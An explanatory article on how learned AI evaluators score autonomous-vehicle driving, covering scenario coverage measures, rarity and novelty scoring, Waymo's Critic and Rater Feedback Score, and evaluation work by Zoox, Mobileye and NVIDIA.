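# How AI Evaluators Score Autonomous Driving: Scenario Coverage, Confidence and Disagreement

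## Why driving tests use AI evaluators

An autonomous vehicle's driving system is the software that perceives the road, predicts what other road users will do and plans the vehicle's motion. Before a developer lets a new version carry passengers, someone has to judge how well it drives. Developers now give part of that work to AI evaluators, which are learned models that take in recorded or simulated driving and return a score, a label or an answer to a question. They do this mainly because fleets and simulators produce far more driving than people could watch.

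The quality of these evaluators matters more in the United States because the country has no federal performance standard for autonomous vehicles. Developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough to drive alone, as Axios reported in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

A driving system usually outputs a trajectory, a series of positions for the vehicle over the next few seconds, and a controller turns that into steering, braking and acceleration. Some "end-to-end" systems go straight from camera pixels to steering commands. Others, such as NVIDIA's open driving model Alpamayo 2 Super, output a trajectory along with written reasons for the plan and the name of the manoeuvre, such as yielding or changing lanes. An evaluator might score any of these outputs, but a good score on one doesn't guarantee that the others are good. A model could write a sensible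 explanation and still plan a path that hits a parked car.

Evaluators usually work on short clips of recorded or simulated driving rather than whole journeys. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drew its test material from a public NVIDIA collection of more than 300,000 clips, each 20 seconds long. A public dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has 8-second clips from eight synchronised cameras.

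A scenario is the kind of traffic situation a clip shows. Waymo sorts its dataset into ten groups, including intersections, cyclists, construction zones, debris on the road, and a group for everything else. The groups overlap, so a cyclist at an intersection could go in either of two. *Video VLMs as Judges on Waymo's E2E Driving Set* (vionwinnie, 2026) is a blog post about tests of three vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. It reports that in some "cyclist" clips, the cyclist is visible only from the rear cameras for most of the clip's eight seconds.

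### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the system's plan never takes effect. A tester feeds the system a recording and compares the trajectory it proposes with the recording. The simplest comparison is the distance between the proposed path and the one the recorded driver took. NVIDIA reports this kind of distance as one of its main figures for Alpamayo 2 Super. On 1,434 difficult samples, the closest of six proposed trajectories was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded one over 6.4 seconds.

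Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but everything outside the car follows the recording. NVIDIA notes that if the system proposes a lane change, the car in the next lane may continue along its recorded path, regardless of what a real driver would have done. Distance from the recording is also a crude standard, because two careful drivers would pass the same stopped van by different margins and the recording shows only one of them.

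*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) defines a closed-loop test as one in which each of the system's actions updates the state of the simulator, which shapes the next sensor images the system receives. NVIDIA ran Alpamayo 2 Super this way through 913 reconstructed scenes, because collisions, road departures and near misses can arise only once the model's driving has changed the scene.

The surrounding traffic reacts to the car only if the simulator includes models of how other road users behave. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, uses "open-loop" for any replay in which the traffic moves but ignores the car, and "closed-loop" only when the traffic responds.

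The reliability of a closed-loop result depends on how realistic its simulator is. Yongjoon Lee, director of simulation at the robotaxi company Zoox, told The Robot Report that simulation is always an approximation and that its differences from reality can show up in unexpected ways. Public measures of realism come mostly from the companies that build the simulators. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the developer Waabi put its simulator's realism at 99.7% using its own paired testing method, and Waymo cited internal benchmarks.

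*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers a compromise between the two kinds of test. Its method takes the system's planned trajectory, then scores the system again on synthetic views of places where it might have ended up, giving the most weight to views near the planned endpoint. Across 83 planners, the results tracked full closed-loop scores closely (R² = 0.8), though this leaves about a fifth of the variation between planners unexplained.

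### More driving than people can watch

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the total was growing by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That rate is nearly 4 million miles a week, or some 190,000 hours of driving at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour. Watching every minute once would take about 4,800 people working full time.

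Simulated miles far outnumber road miles. In the August 2026 post, Waymo said that its evaluator, the Critic, examines the millions of road miles its cars travel each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. The wording leaves unclear whether the simulated figure is also weekly. Either way, watching 10 billion miles at the same 20 miles per hour would take about 57,000 years. GM says it simulates roughly 100 years of human driving every day.

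Much of this material is also misleading. Qi Hommes of Zoox told The Robot Report that a simulator will sometimes make a pedestrian suddenly appear in the road, so the log shows what looks like a collision. Engineers then have to work out whether the failure could happen on a real street. Hommes called this sorting "pretty intense", and Lee said that Zoox now uses AI to find the relevant cases. An evaluator therefore saves labour by scoring driving that nobody will watch and by selecting the cases for people to review.

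### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo is the best-documented industrial case. Its earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes three systems that the company derives from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver plans the vehicle's motion, the Simulator generates virtual worlds for it to drive in, and the Critic evaluates the driving.

The shared model has a fast component that fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, and a slower vision-language model for scenes that need more interpretation. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the car should turn round or take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. A decoder combines both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories.

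Waymo adapts the foundation model separately to each of the three tasks, producing three kinds of large "teacher" model. These are too big to run in a car, or in the cloud over hundreds of millions of miles. So Waymo distils them by training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. The Critic's teachers analyse driving behaviour and produce signals that Waymo uses to train the students and to assemble evaluation datasets automatically. The students then search the driving logs for interesting or problematic stretches and give feedback on the quality of the driving, including safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels.

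The Critic enters Waymo's development cycle at two points:

1. The Critic flags poor driving from the fleet's driverless trips.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the Driver on them.
3. The revised Driver runs in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.
4. Waymo applies its wider safety framework, and only then releases the new version to the road.

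The Critic also helps supply the rewards and penalties when the Driver trains in simulation, so the same evaluator shapes the driving it later checks.

Waymo built its Simulator's generator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive 3D environments. The generator outputs camera and lidar data. Engineers can rerun a recorded drive with a different decision, for instance to check whether the Driver could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

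All of this is Waymo's own account. Neither of its posts includes figures for how often the Critic passes bad driving, how often it flags good driving, or how often people overrule it. Crash rates can't substitute for those figures. El Español gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, but those numbers reflect the whole operation, including sensors and maps, and Waymo could have a good record even with a mediocre Critic. Waymo also has a commercial interest in how it presents its work. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* pointed out that the standards promoted in the August post favour a company with a long head start.

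Waymo has been more open about a different tool, the Reference Driver, a model of a careful and competent human driver that serves as its benchmark for avoiding crashes. Waymo (2026) counts a dozen published papers on models of this type. These papers address a narrower question than the Critic does and are not evidence of the Critic's accuracy.

### What other developers have disclosed

Zoox has published the framework behind its release decisions, which CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints. Before any safety-relevant software release, the company estimates how many miles its robotaxis would drive per collision, per injury and per death. When it replays fleet logs through new software, it uses machine learning to select clips, favouring rare and safety-critical events. The framework does not describe a learned model that grades the driving. However, a Zoox job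 advertisement, *Principal Software Engineer, Autonomy Evaluation*, mentions foundation models for "offline validation and/or triage", which suggests that the company does more than it has described.

In *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues at GM (2026) call the search for rare scenarios essential to assessing risk and creating tests. The chief technology officer of the robotaxi developer Pony.ai argued in KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate* that a brittle checklist of handwritten rules cannot define good driving. The argument is about the reward used in training, but it applies equally to test scores.

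NVIDIA has been the most explicit about using AI evaluators. It offers Alpamayo 2 Super as an "evaluation critic", among other roles, and its researchers built an evaluator called DriveJudge and publicly compared its verdicts with human ones.

### Three jobs that share a name

People use "AI evaluation" for at least three jobs in this field. One is judging driving behaviour. For DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues had people label whether the driving in a clip was reasonable in its context. The resulting dataset has 33,577 two-second windows, 15.3% of them labelled as failures. An evaluator does this job well if its scores separate the failures from the rest. The model in *DriveCritic* (2025) has a related task, choosing the better of two trajectories for the same scene. This ranks the trajectories but doesn't show whether either is acceptable, since both could be bad.

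Classifying a driving scenario is a different task from judging the driving. The title of vionwinnie's post calls the three VLMs "judges", but they were only asked to assign each of 50 clips to one of Waymo's ten groups. They got 10, 5 and 7 right, where random guessing would average 5. The sample is small, and the models had no special training for the task. Their poor results also don't show whether they could tell a safe overtaking manoeuvre from a dangerous one.

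The remaining job is grading a model's text answers about a scene. The developer Wayve created LingoQA, a benchmark of questions about driving scenes, and a grader for it. PromptLayer's *Lingo-Judge* describes the grader as a text classifier whose input is the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, with no video. An article in Towards Data Science reports 28,400 trial gradings on LingoQA, in which the best grader, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.857 with the reference grades. That is a respectable result for grading text answers, but correctly accepting "the van has stopped" doesn't show whether a grader would notice that the car passed the van too closely.

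Alpamayo 2 Super shows how easily evidence that a model does one job well can be mistaken for evidence that it does another. NVIDIA suggests using the model as a critic and reports that it ranked first of 37 models on LingoQA. NVIDIA's other results cover the model's own trajectories, its manoeuvre labels, its answers about scenes and the quality of its automatic annotations. None of these results measures how well it detects bad driving by another system, which is a critic's job.

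### One clip from start to finish

In an invented example, a 12-second clip shows a self-driving car approaching a delivery van stopped in a narrow street. The car slows, edges half a metre over the lane line, passes the van and moves back.

A classifier first groups the clip with others of its kind, under a heading such as "passing a stopped vehicle", so the developer can see how many similar cases it already has. If the classifier mistakenly groups the clip with ordinary lane-following, a car that crosses the line to pass a stopped vehicle will later look faulty.

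Then an evaluator scores the driving. A fixed lane-keeping rule would mark the car down for crossing the line. Sun and colleagues designed DriveJudge for such cases. Its VLM interprets the scene and can leave the lane-keeping rule out of the score when the car has to go round an obstacle, while collision rules still count. Suppose such an evaluator passes the clip with a confidence of 0.7. If it is well calibrated, about three in ten of its verdicts at that level are wrong, which is a high error rate for judging a car that drives among people.

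The developer also runs a second evaluator on the clip. It rates the line crossing as acceptable but fails the clip because the car left only 60 centimetres beside the van's door, which could have opened. Under the developer's rules, modest confidence and disagreement are together enough to flag the clip, so a person watches it and gives a verdict. The developer can use that verdict as a human reference label to check both evaluators, and might also turn the clip into a test for the next version of the software.

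If both evaluators had passed the clip with high confidence, nobody would have looked at it. If 60 centimetres was in fact too close, the clip would be a missed failure, and neither the scores nor the confidences would show the mistake. To estimate how often this happens, the developer has to have people watch an audit sample, which is a random selection of the clips that no evaluator flagged.

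## Covering the range of scenarios and finding rare ones

To judge whether their tests cover enough of what happens on the road, developers group clips into scenarios and count the scenarios. The number of clips is a poor measure of coverage, because a million clips of motorway cruising may cover less than a thousand varied ones. The choice of grouping affects almost every figure that follows, including how complete a test set looks and which clips seem rare.

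### Turning clips into countable scenarios

The simplest grouping is a fixed list of categories. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset into eleven: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris, special vehicles, "Spotlight" and "Others". That is one more than the ten in vionwinnie's test of three VLMs. The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), keeps all eleven. Spotlight holds difficult scenes that Waymo found by searching its database with Gemini, Google's multimodal model, so the label describes how Waymo found a clip rather than what happens in it.

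The categories are narrow. For example, a clip qualifies as "cyclists" only if it shows a cyclist losing control nearby or an interaction with a group of cyclists, so a lone rider pedalling steadily along the kerb doesn't count. Waymo applied such criteria automatically, using the object positions, tracks and maps that its software had already attached to the logs. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic rules kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept roughly 30% of that, which gives the 0.03% that Waymo quotes as the frequency of its long-tail scenarios. The figure is the share of miles that passed both the rules and the review, so any unusual event that matched no rule is counted as ordinary driving.

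The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, and the eight-second clips in the blog's tests are excerpts from them.

A category like "cut-in" covers both a gentle merge and a violent swerve. Testers can separate them by describing each cut-in with parameters, such as the car's speed and the gap to the other vehicle, and testing across a range of values. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes one way to set the range. Researchers fitted a distribution to each parameter and treated the values that capture 99% of it as "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Their method assumes that the parameters are independent, which is doubtful for speed and gap.

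The number of combinations also grows quickly. Dividing speed into 13 bands and gap into 20 gives 260 combinations, and adding ten bands for the other vehicle's relative speed brings the total to 2,600. Where to divide the bands is a matter of choice, since traffic has no natural boundary at 50 kilometres per hour.

Learned embeddings can be used to group driving clips into scenario categories without handwritten definitions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a clip. Similar clips get similar lists, so a clustering program can group them. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this type on three-second scenes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each scene gives the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles.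 The model has to reconstruct the scene from a single entry in a catalogue of fixed size, and each entry becomes a scenario category. People still have to choose the size of the catalogue and look at the clips in each category to find out what they have in common.

### What coverage measures leave out

The TNO-led review classifies coverage measures by whether they give a percentage and whether a developer could realistically reach 100%. Measures of how stable the data are don't give a percentage. Measures of volume in parameter space give one that never reaches 100%. The review classifies the other measures in the table as ones for which 100% is achievable.

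| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the data | How much the estimated spread of scenarios still shifts as more clips arrive | A finishing line, since the scale gives no threshold for "enough" |
| Volume of parameter space | The space around recorded values of speed, gap and so on, as a share of an estimated total | Certainty about the total, which depends on an assumed growth curve |
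| Listed states or regions | The share of a list, written before testing, that the tests reached | Whatever nobody put on the list |
| One parameter at a time | The share of each parameter's range that the tests reached | Combinations, such as high speed with a short gap |
| Tags | Pairs of scenario category and tag that have enough clips | Features without a tag, and combinations of several tags |
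| Time and road users | The share of recorded moments, or of relevant road users, that fall within some scenario | Situations that never occurred in the recordings |
| Neuron coverage | The share of a driving network's artificial neurons that the tests activate | Which traffic situations the tests contained |

Measuring coverage one parameter at a time can miss many untested combinations. In the cut-in example, 20 well-chosen clips could include every speed band and every gap band, giving 100% coverage of both parameters, but they would cover at most 20 of the 260 combinations, or under 8%.

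*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) gives a formula for the tag-based measure. A tag is a feature such as "vehicle on the left" or "slower vehicle". The developer sets a required number of clips, n, for each category-tag pair, counts the clips for each pair up to n, and divides the total by n times the number of pairs. Suppose n is 10 and four pairs have 25, 10, 4 and 0 clips. The first two count as 10 each, so coverage is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0) / 40, or 60%. Capping each count at n keeps extra clips for one pair from making up for missing clips in another.

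*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) uses a simpler ratio, the number of scenario classes observed divided by the number the classifier can represent. It also counts the clips in each class and lists the missing classes. An engineer planning the next test drives would probably find that list more useful than the ratio.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp tried their measures on highD, treating each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the car under test. With ten scenario categories, about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list. They point out that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%. A developer could therefore raise its coverage figure by adding categories, without recording any more driving.

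Low tag coverage can also mislead, because the missing combinations may be ones no car will ever meet. The 2025 review gives the example of rain inside a tunnel.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All of these measures compare the tests with a list, a range or a set of recordings that the developer already has. The Good–Turing estimate deals with what is missing from it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park while working on Enigma ciphers, according to the reference article *Good–Turing frequency estimation*. For scenarios it needs two numbers, the total number of clips (N) and the number of scenario types that appear exactly once (N₁):

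chance that the next clip is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

If 40 scenario types appear exactly once in 100,000 clips, the chance that the next clip shows a type not yet seen is about 40/100,000, or 0.04%. Among the next million clips, the developer should expect about 400 to show types that the first 100,000 didn't contain.

This works because the next clip is about as likely to be of a new type as the last one was. Of the 100,000 clips, 40 are the only example of their type. If each clip was equally likely to arrive last, the probability that the last one was of a new type is 40 in 100,000.

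The 400 are clips rather than types of situation, so several of them could show the same new situation. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious they are, so all 400 could be harmless, or some could show a situation that would lead to a death.

The method assumes that clips are drawn independently from unchanging conditions, which isn't true of driving logs. If six robotaxis pass the same overturned lorry within an hour, the lorry appears six times and no longer counts towards N₁, which makes the collection look more complete than it is. A move to a city with trams would make the old estimate nearly useless. Classification mistakes usually make the collection look less complete. If a classifier wrongly creates a new type for one clip in 10,000, ten of the 40 singletons are false. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out the estimator's worst-case error for a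 given sample size and number of types, but this bound on sampling error doesn't account for repeated recordings of the same event.

### How finer categories change the answer

Suppose the developer splits every type in the same 100,000 clips by day and night, and again by wet and dry road. Many types with a handful of clips now have subtypes with only one. If the number of single-clip types rises from 40 to 300, the estimated chance that the next clip is of an unseen type becomes 0.3%, or 3,000 clips in the next million. If the developer instead merges everything into Waymo's eleven categories, probably none has only one clip, and the estimate falls to zero. Treating every clip as its own type gives 100%. An estimate of unseen scenarios therefore can't be interpreted without the list of types used to compute it.

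Roßberg and colleagues found the same effect in real traffic data. They made catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories and calculated how many scenes a dataset would need for a 95% chance of containing every category at least once. To allow for unknown categories, they added one imaginary category with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The dataset would need 3,853 scenes for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. Their training set had 9,841 scenes, so by this standard it was complete for the 64-category catalogue but far from complete for the other two.

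The jump probably came from rarer real categories in the finer catalogues. To have a 95% chance of seeing a category at least once, a developer needs about three divided by its probability in scenes, or 3,000 scenes for the imaginary category. A requirement near 30,000 suggests that the rarer real categories had a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly one scene in the training set. When the researchers made the imaginary category much rarer, at 1 in 100,000, it raised the requirement to about 300,000 scenes for all three catalogues.

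These numbers don't apply to real motorways. The researchers balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right each made up about a third of the scenes, and they ran fewer simulations than their formula required. They also found no good way to choose the number of categories. Catalogues with more categories reconstructed unseen scenes more accurately but were no better at predicting whether a vehicle would change lanes.

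More driving may not reveal enough of a system's weaknesses either. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that expose these weaknesses have a heavy-tailed distribution, with very many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them before release could be too expensive.

### Scoring the rarity of a single clip

Coverage describes a whole collection, so a developer who wants to pick out individual clips needs a rarity score for each one. The most direct score is how often the clip's category occurs. The 2025 review treats rarity as low exposure, meaning few expected encounters per hour or per kilometre. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has a coarse version of this measure, with four exposure classes a factor of ten apart and a fifth for situations considered too unlikely to take into account.

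Scoring a clip's rarity by how often its category occurs is easy to explain to a regulator, but it gives every clip in a category the same score. That score also depends on how narrowly the category is defined. A clip of a car passing a delivery van is common under "passing a stopped vehicle" but might be unique under "passing a stopped van with its door opening as a cyclist approaches".

Some teams ask a model to judge rarity. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the front-camera images from several driving datasets and asked for a rarity score from 0 to 100, with reasons. Waymo's dataset scored highest throughout, and its rarest tenth averaged about 93. This is some evidence that the selection worked, but the prompt defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, so the score doesn't measure frequency. Gemini had also helped find the Spotlight clips, which presumably gave Waymo's dataset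 some advantage.

A program can score how rare a clip is by its distance from other clips in embedding space, without using categories or a prompt. It finds the few clips whose embeddings are most similar to the new clip's and measures how far away they are. The greater the distance, the higher the score. Depending on what the embedding represents, an unusual camera tint can raise the score as much as an unusual event.

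Another method hides part of a video and has a model predict what is missing. A model trained on ordinary driving should predict ordinary driving well, so a large error should indicate something unfamiliar.

### A novelty score that recognised the dataset

Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tested masked prediction and nearest-neighbour distance as ways to find clips worth a person's time. They used V-JEPA 2, a Meta video model that turns footage into embeddings, without changing it. They masked half of the patches in each pair of frames and trained a small predictor to estimate the embedding of the complete frames from that of the masked ones. A clip's novelty score was the average distance between the predicted and true embeddings. The predictor trained only on nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore.

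The study measured success by average precision. To compute it, one goes down the ranked list, notes at each review-worthy clip the share of clips so far that are review-worthy, and averages those shares. If a list has two such clips, in first and fourth place, the result is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of review-worthy clips in the set.

The first test had 64 clips, half of them review-worthy. The routine clips all came from nuScenes, while 22 of the 32 review-worthy ones came from Waymo's open dataset or from BDD100K, another public collection. The researchers considered this setup natural, since a fleet's new footage often comes from different cameras and cities. The novelty score had an average precision of 0.89, against a chance level of 0.50.

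The same trained predictor then ranked 83 clips, all from nuScenes, of which 20 were review-worthy. Its average precision fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 expected by chance.

The novelty score mostly reflected which dataset a clip came from. When a nuScenes clip was compared with a clip from one of the other two datasets, the nuScenes clip was ranked as less novel 96.5% of the time. The average score was 0.027 for nuScenes clips and 0.103 for the others. Since most of the review-worthy clips in the first test came from the other two datasets, a detector that only recognised unfamiliar footage could do very well without recognising anything about the driving.

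Pavuluri and colleagues also wanted to know whether the embeddings contained any useful information at all. They trained a supervised probe, in this case a simple logistic regression, on 437 nuScenes clips that two people had labelled, from scenes that didn't appear in the test. Here are the results on the 83 clips, where "top ten" is the number of review-worthy clips among the ten that the method ranked highest:

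| Method | Average precision | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 2.4 expected |
| Masked-prediction novelty | 0.29 | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.30 | 2 |
| Supervised probe | 0.50 | 6 |

A predictor with random weights also scored 0.30, so training had added nothing. Training on five times as much footage didn't help either, as the score was 0.28. The embeddings contained the information, but extracting it required human labels.

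The probe's lead over the rest, 0.50 against 0.30, is less clear than it looks. With only 20 review-worthy clips, a few changes of rank would shift these figures considerably. On another measure, the chance that a random review-worthy clip outranks a random routine one, the probe scored 0.66 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.63. Most of the probe's advantage was at the top of the list, though that is the part a busy reviewer sees. On the 437 labelled clips, where chance was 0.21, both unsupervised scores exceeded 0.31, so they probably carry a weak signal.

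The study tested one video model, one way of masking and one way of averaging embeddings over a clip, so it doesn't prove that novelty scores fail in general. The averaging can also hide a brief event in a corner of the frame. Still, the findings are a reason to distrust any result when the interesting clips and the dull ones come from different sources. The researchers recommend drawing both kinds of clip from every source and also reporting a supervised probe. A developer that fits new cameras to its fleet could run into the same problem, with thousands of clips flagged as novel because of the lens.

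### Searching through written descriptions

Evaluators can also use written descriptions of clips to look for rare scenarios. A VLM describes each clip, a second model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and a clustering program looks for groups that nobody has named yet. *Discovering New Scenarios in Waymo's 'Others' Bucket* (2026), a follow-up on the same blog as the three-VLM test, tried this on all 22 "Others" clips in the dataset's validation set.

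Clusters could reflect a model's writing habits rather than the scenes themselves. If a model begins most of its descriptions of night scenes with the same phrase, that phrase alone could put those clips in one cluster. The post therefore used two VLMs, Cosmos-Reason 2 and Molmo2, to describe the clips separately, and kept only clusters that both sets of descriptions produced.

Each model's descriptions produced two clusters, with 10 clips left over for Cosmos and 4 for Molmo. Agreement between the two groupings was 0.161, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Random shuffling produced agreement that high about 3% of the time. Only one pair of clusters overlapped more than chance would explain. One cluster in the pair had three clips and the other had those three plus two more, and all of them showed driving at night.

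That result is weak, as the post acknowledges. When each model described the same clips again, the clusters often changed. Night driving is also a lighting condition, whereas most of Waymo's categories are about events or road users. The post suggests that some clips may have landed in "Others" because darkness hid the details needed to label them better. It also suggests that the method may favour things VLMs describe well, like light and weather, over the subtler cases a developer would most like to find, such as a driver misled by ambiguous lane markings.

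### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built a much larger search tool on similar principles. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a company post from May, describes an AI agent named Meteor that looks for whole classes of failure.

Mobileye argues that if a model's error shrinks only with the tenth root of the amount of training data, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Training on average error also gives a developer little reason to fix rare failures. A system could fail every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, with little effect on the average. Mobileye instead wants to find the named scenario with the worst average error across many variations and concentrate training there. Averaging within the scenario keeps training from focusing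 on a single mislabelled image.

Meteor searches an index that Mobileye says covers millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a VLM writes a description of about 120 words and scores rarity, visibility and complexity. Engineers and the agent can search by text, embedding or score, such as for night scenes with a rarity score above 6.

In the post's main example, a detection model has missed some pedestrians in its training images. Meteor proposes that the model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together, and so scores partly hidden people too low. It then searches for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", picks the most informative results and runs the detection model on them. If the model's error on these images is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the images on for training. If there isn't enough real footage,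 a generative model creates synthetic footage.

The check for reproducibility improves on flagging odd clips one at a time because it separates recurring failures from one-off ones. But the post gives no measured results, such as how many failure classes Meteor has found, how often its explanations were wrong or how much the driving improved. The search also begins with failures on the training set, where Mobileye has reference answers to compare with. And since the post defines a reproducible error as one that the agent can name, the search might miss failures that are hard to put into words.

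### Weighting scenarios by difficulty

In an earlier paper from Zoox, *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation*, Farid, Schleede and colleagues (2024) combined clusters with a prediction of trouble to choose which recorded scenarios to simulate when simulating all of them would cost too much. They trained a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of its input, on 14 million ten-second snippets of driving. The snippets contained object tracks, traffic signals and road layout, but no video.

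The model's embeddings put similar scenarios close together. In one cluster, the car turned left and gave way to a pedestrian or cyclist, and in another it edged round double-parked vehicles. The team then trained an extra component on 80,000 snippets to predict the probability that a scenario would end in a collision when simulated again, and used this probability as a difficulty score.

The DICE sampling method clusters scenarios by similarity and difficulty, then samples more often from the harder clusters. Each cluster's sampling weight is its average difficulty plus a constant. With a constant of 1, the hardest cluster is at most twice as likely to be sampled as the easiest, and a larger constant narrows that gap.

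For the test, the team simulated all 800,000 scenarios in a validation set, about 50,000 miles of driving, and found 1,300 collisions. A random tenth of the set would contain about 130. Picking the scenarios with the highest difficulty scores found collisions fastest, but it skipped 8% of the clusters entirely. DICE found fewer collisions for the same effort but kept every cluster well represented.

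Sampling from each cluster also lets the developer estimate the overall collision rate. If a cluster has 20,000 scenarios and a sample of 200 produces three collisions, the estimate for the cluster is 300 collisions. The developer does this for each cluster, adds up the results and divides by the total number of scenarios. A sample of only the hardest scenarios can't be scaled up in this way.

The difficulty score reflects the flaws of the simulations and software that produced its labels. The team acknowledges that some of the simulated collisions in the training data were false alarms. The labels also came from earlier versions of Zoox's software, so the score predicts where the old driving system would crash. A new version might handle those scenarios easily and fail in others that the old one handled safely.

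### Rare, dangerous and badly driven

Much of this work doesn't clearly distinguish between rare clips, dangerous clips and clips of bad driving. The usual term for an awkward case, "corner case", doesn't help, since *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) finds that its definition varies across the literature and is often based on specific examples. Three invented clips show that each property can occur without the other two.

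- A light aircraft stands on a trailer in a lay-by, and the self-driving car passes at normal speed in a clear lane. This is rare, but nobody is at risk and the car does nothing wrong.
- On a busy motorway, another driver cuts in a few metres ahead, and the car eases off until the gap is safe again. This is dangerous and well driven, and a large fleet would see it every day.
- At an empty junction on an ordinary route, the car sits through an entire green light. Nothing about the situation is rare or dangerous. The driving is simply bad.

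A rarity score could find the aircraft, and a danger measure such as time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) could find the cut-in. Neither would find the car at the green light, because finding it requires an evaluator that judges what the car did.

The distinction may also explain part of the V-JEPA result. Pavuluri and colleagues describe review-worthy clips as ones with reckless driving, unexpected manoeuvres or broken traffic rules. A car that runs a red light can look much like any other car crossing a junction, so even a perfect measure of visual novelty might rank it low. Zoox's difficulty score mixes two other things, because a simulated collision can result from a dangerous situation or from a weakness in the software. Developers choosing clips for review therefore have reason to combine rarity with other signals, starting with a score for the driving.

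## Scoring a drive with rules, learned models or both

An evaluator can score driving with fixed rules, a learned model or both. The methods below are ordered roughly from the simplest to the most recent. They differ most on clips like the stopped van, where a good driver has to break a rule.

### Distance from a recorded drive

The simplest score is the average displacement error (ADE), which is the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones at matching moments. The final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last position.

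Both errors penalise any good plan that differs from the recorded one, such as waiting behind the van when the recorded driver went round it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between ADE and their closed-loop scores. Displacement error also can't reveal the recorded driver's mistakes, because that driver's distance from the recording is always zero.

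### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Xu and colleagues designed the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) to allow for more than one good way to drive. For each clip, people pick the moment when the car has to make its decision. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment, software narrows these to a handful, and trained raters choose three. At least one of the three must show good driving, and the others usually show worse driving.

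Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when faults combine. The best of the three trajectories always scores at least 6, Waymo's minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory.

A new plan gets its score from the rated trajectories near it. The formula compares positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead:

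score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1) if d is above 1, otherwise the full rating

Here d is the larger of two ratios, the plan's sideways error divided by the allowed sideways error and its lengthwise error divided by the allowed lengthwise error. The allowance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. These allowances apply at 11 metres per second and above, and shrink to half at walking pace. The method takes the best score from the three trajectories, averages the two time points, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

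Suppose raters gave 10 to a trajectory that starts at 6.2 metres per second and passes the van. At that speed the allowances are three-quarters of full size. At 3 seconds, a plan is 0.9 metres to the side of that trajectory and the allowance is 0.75 metres, so its d is 1.2 and it scores 6.3. If it is within the allowance at 5 seconds, it scores 10 there, and its RFS is about 8.2.

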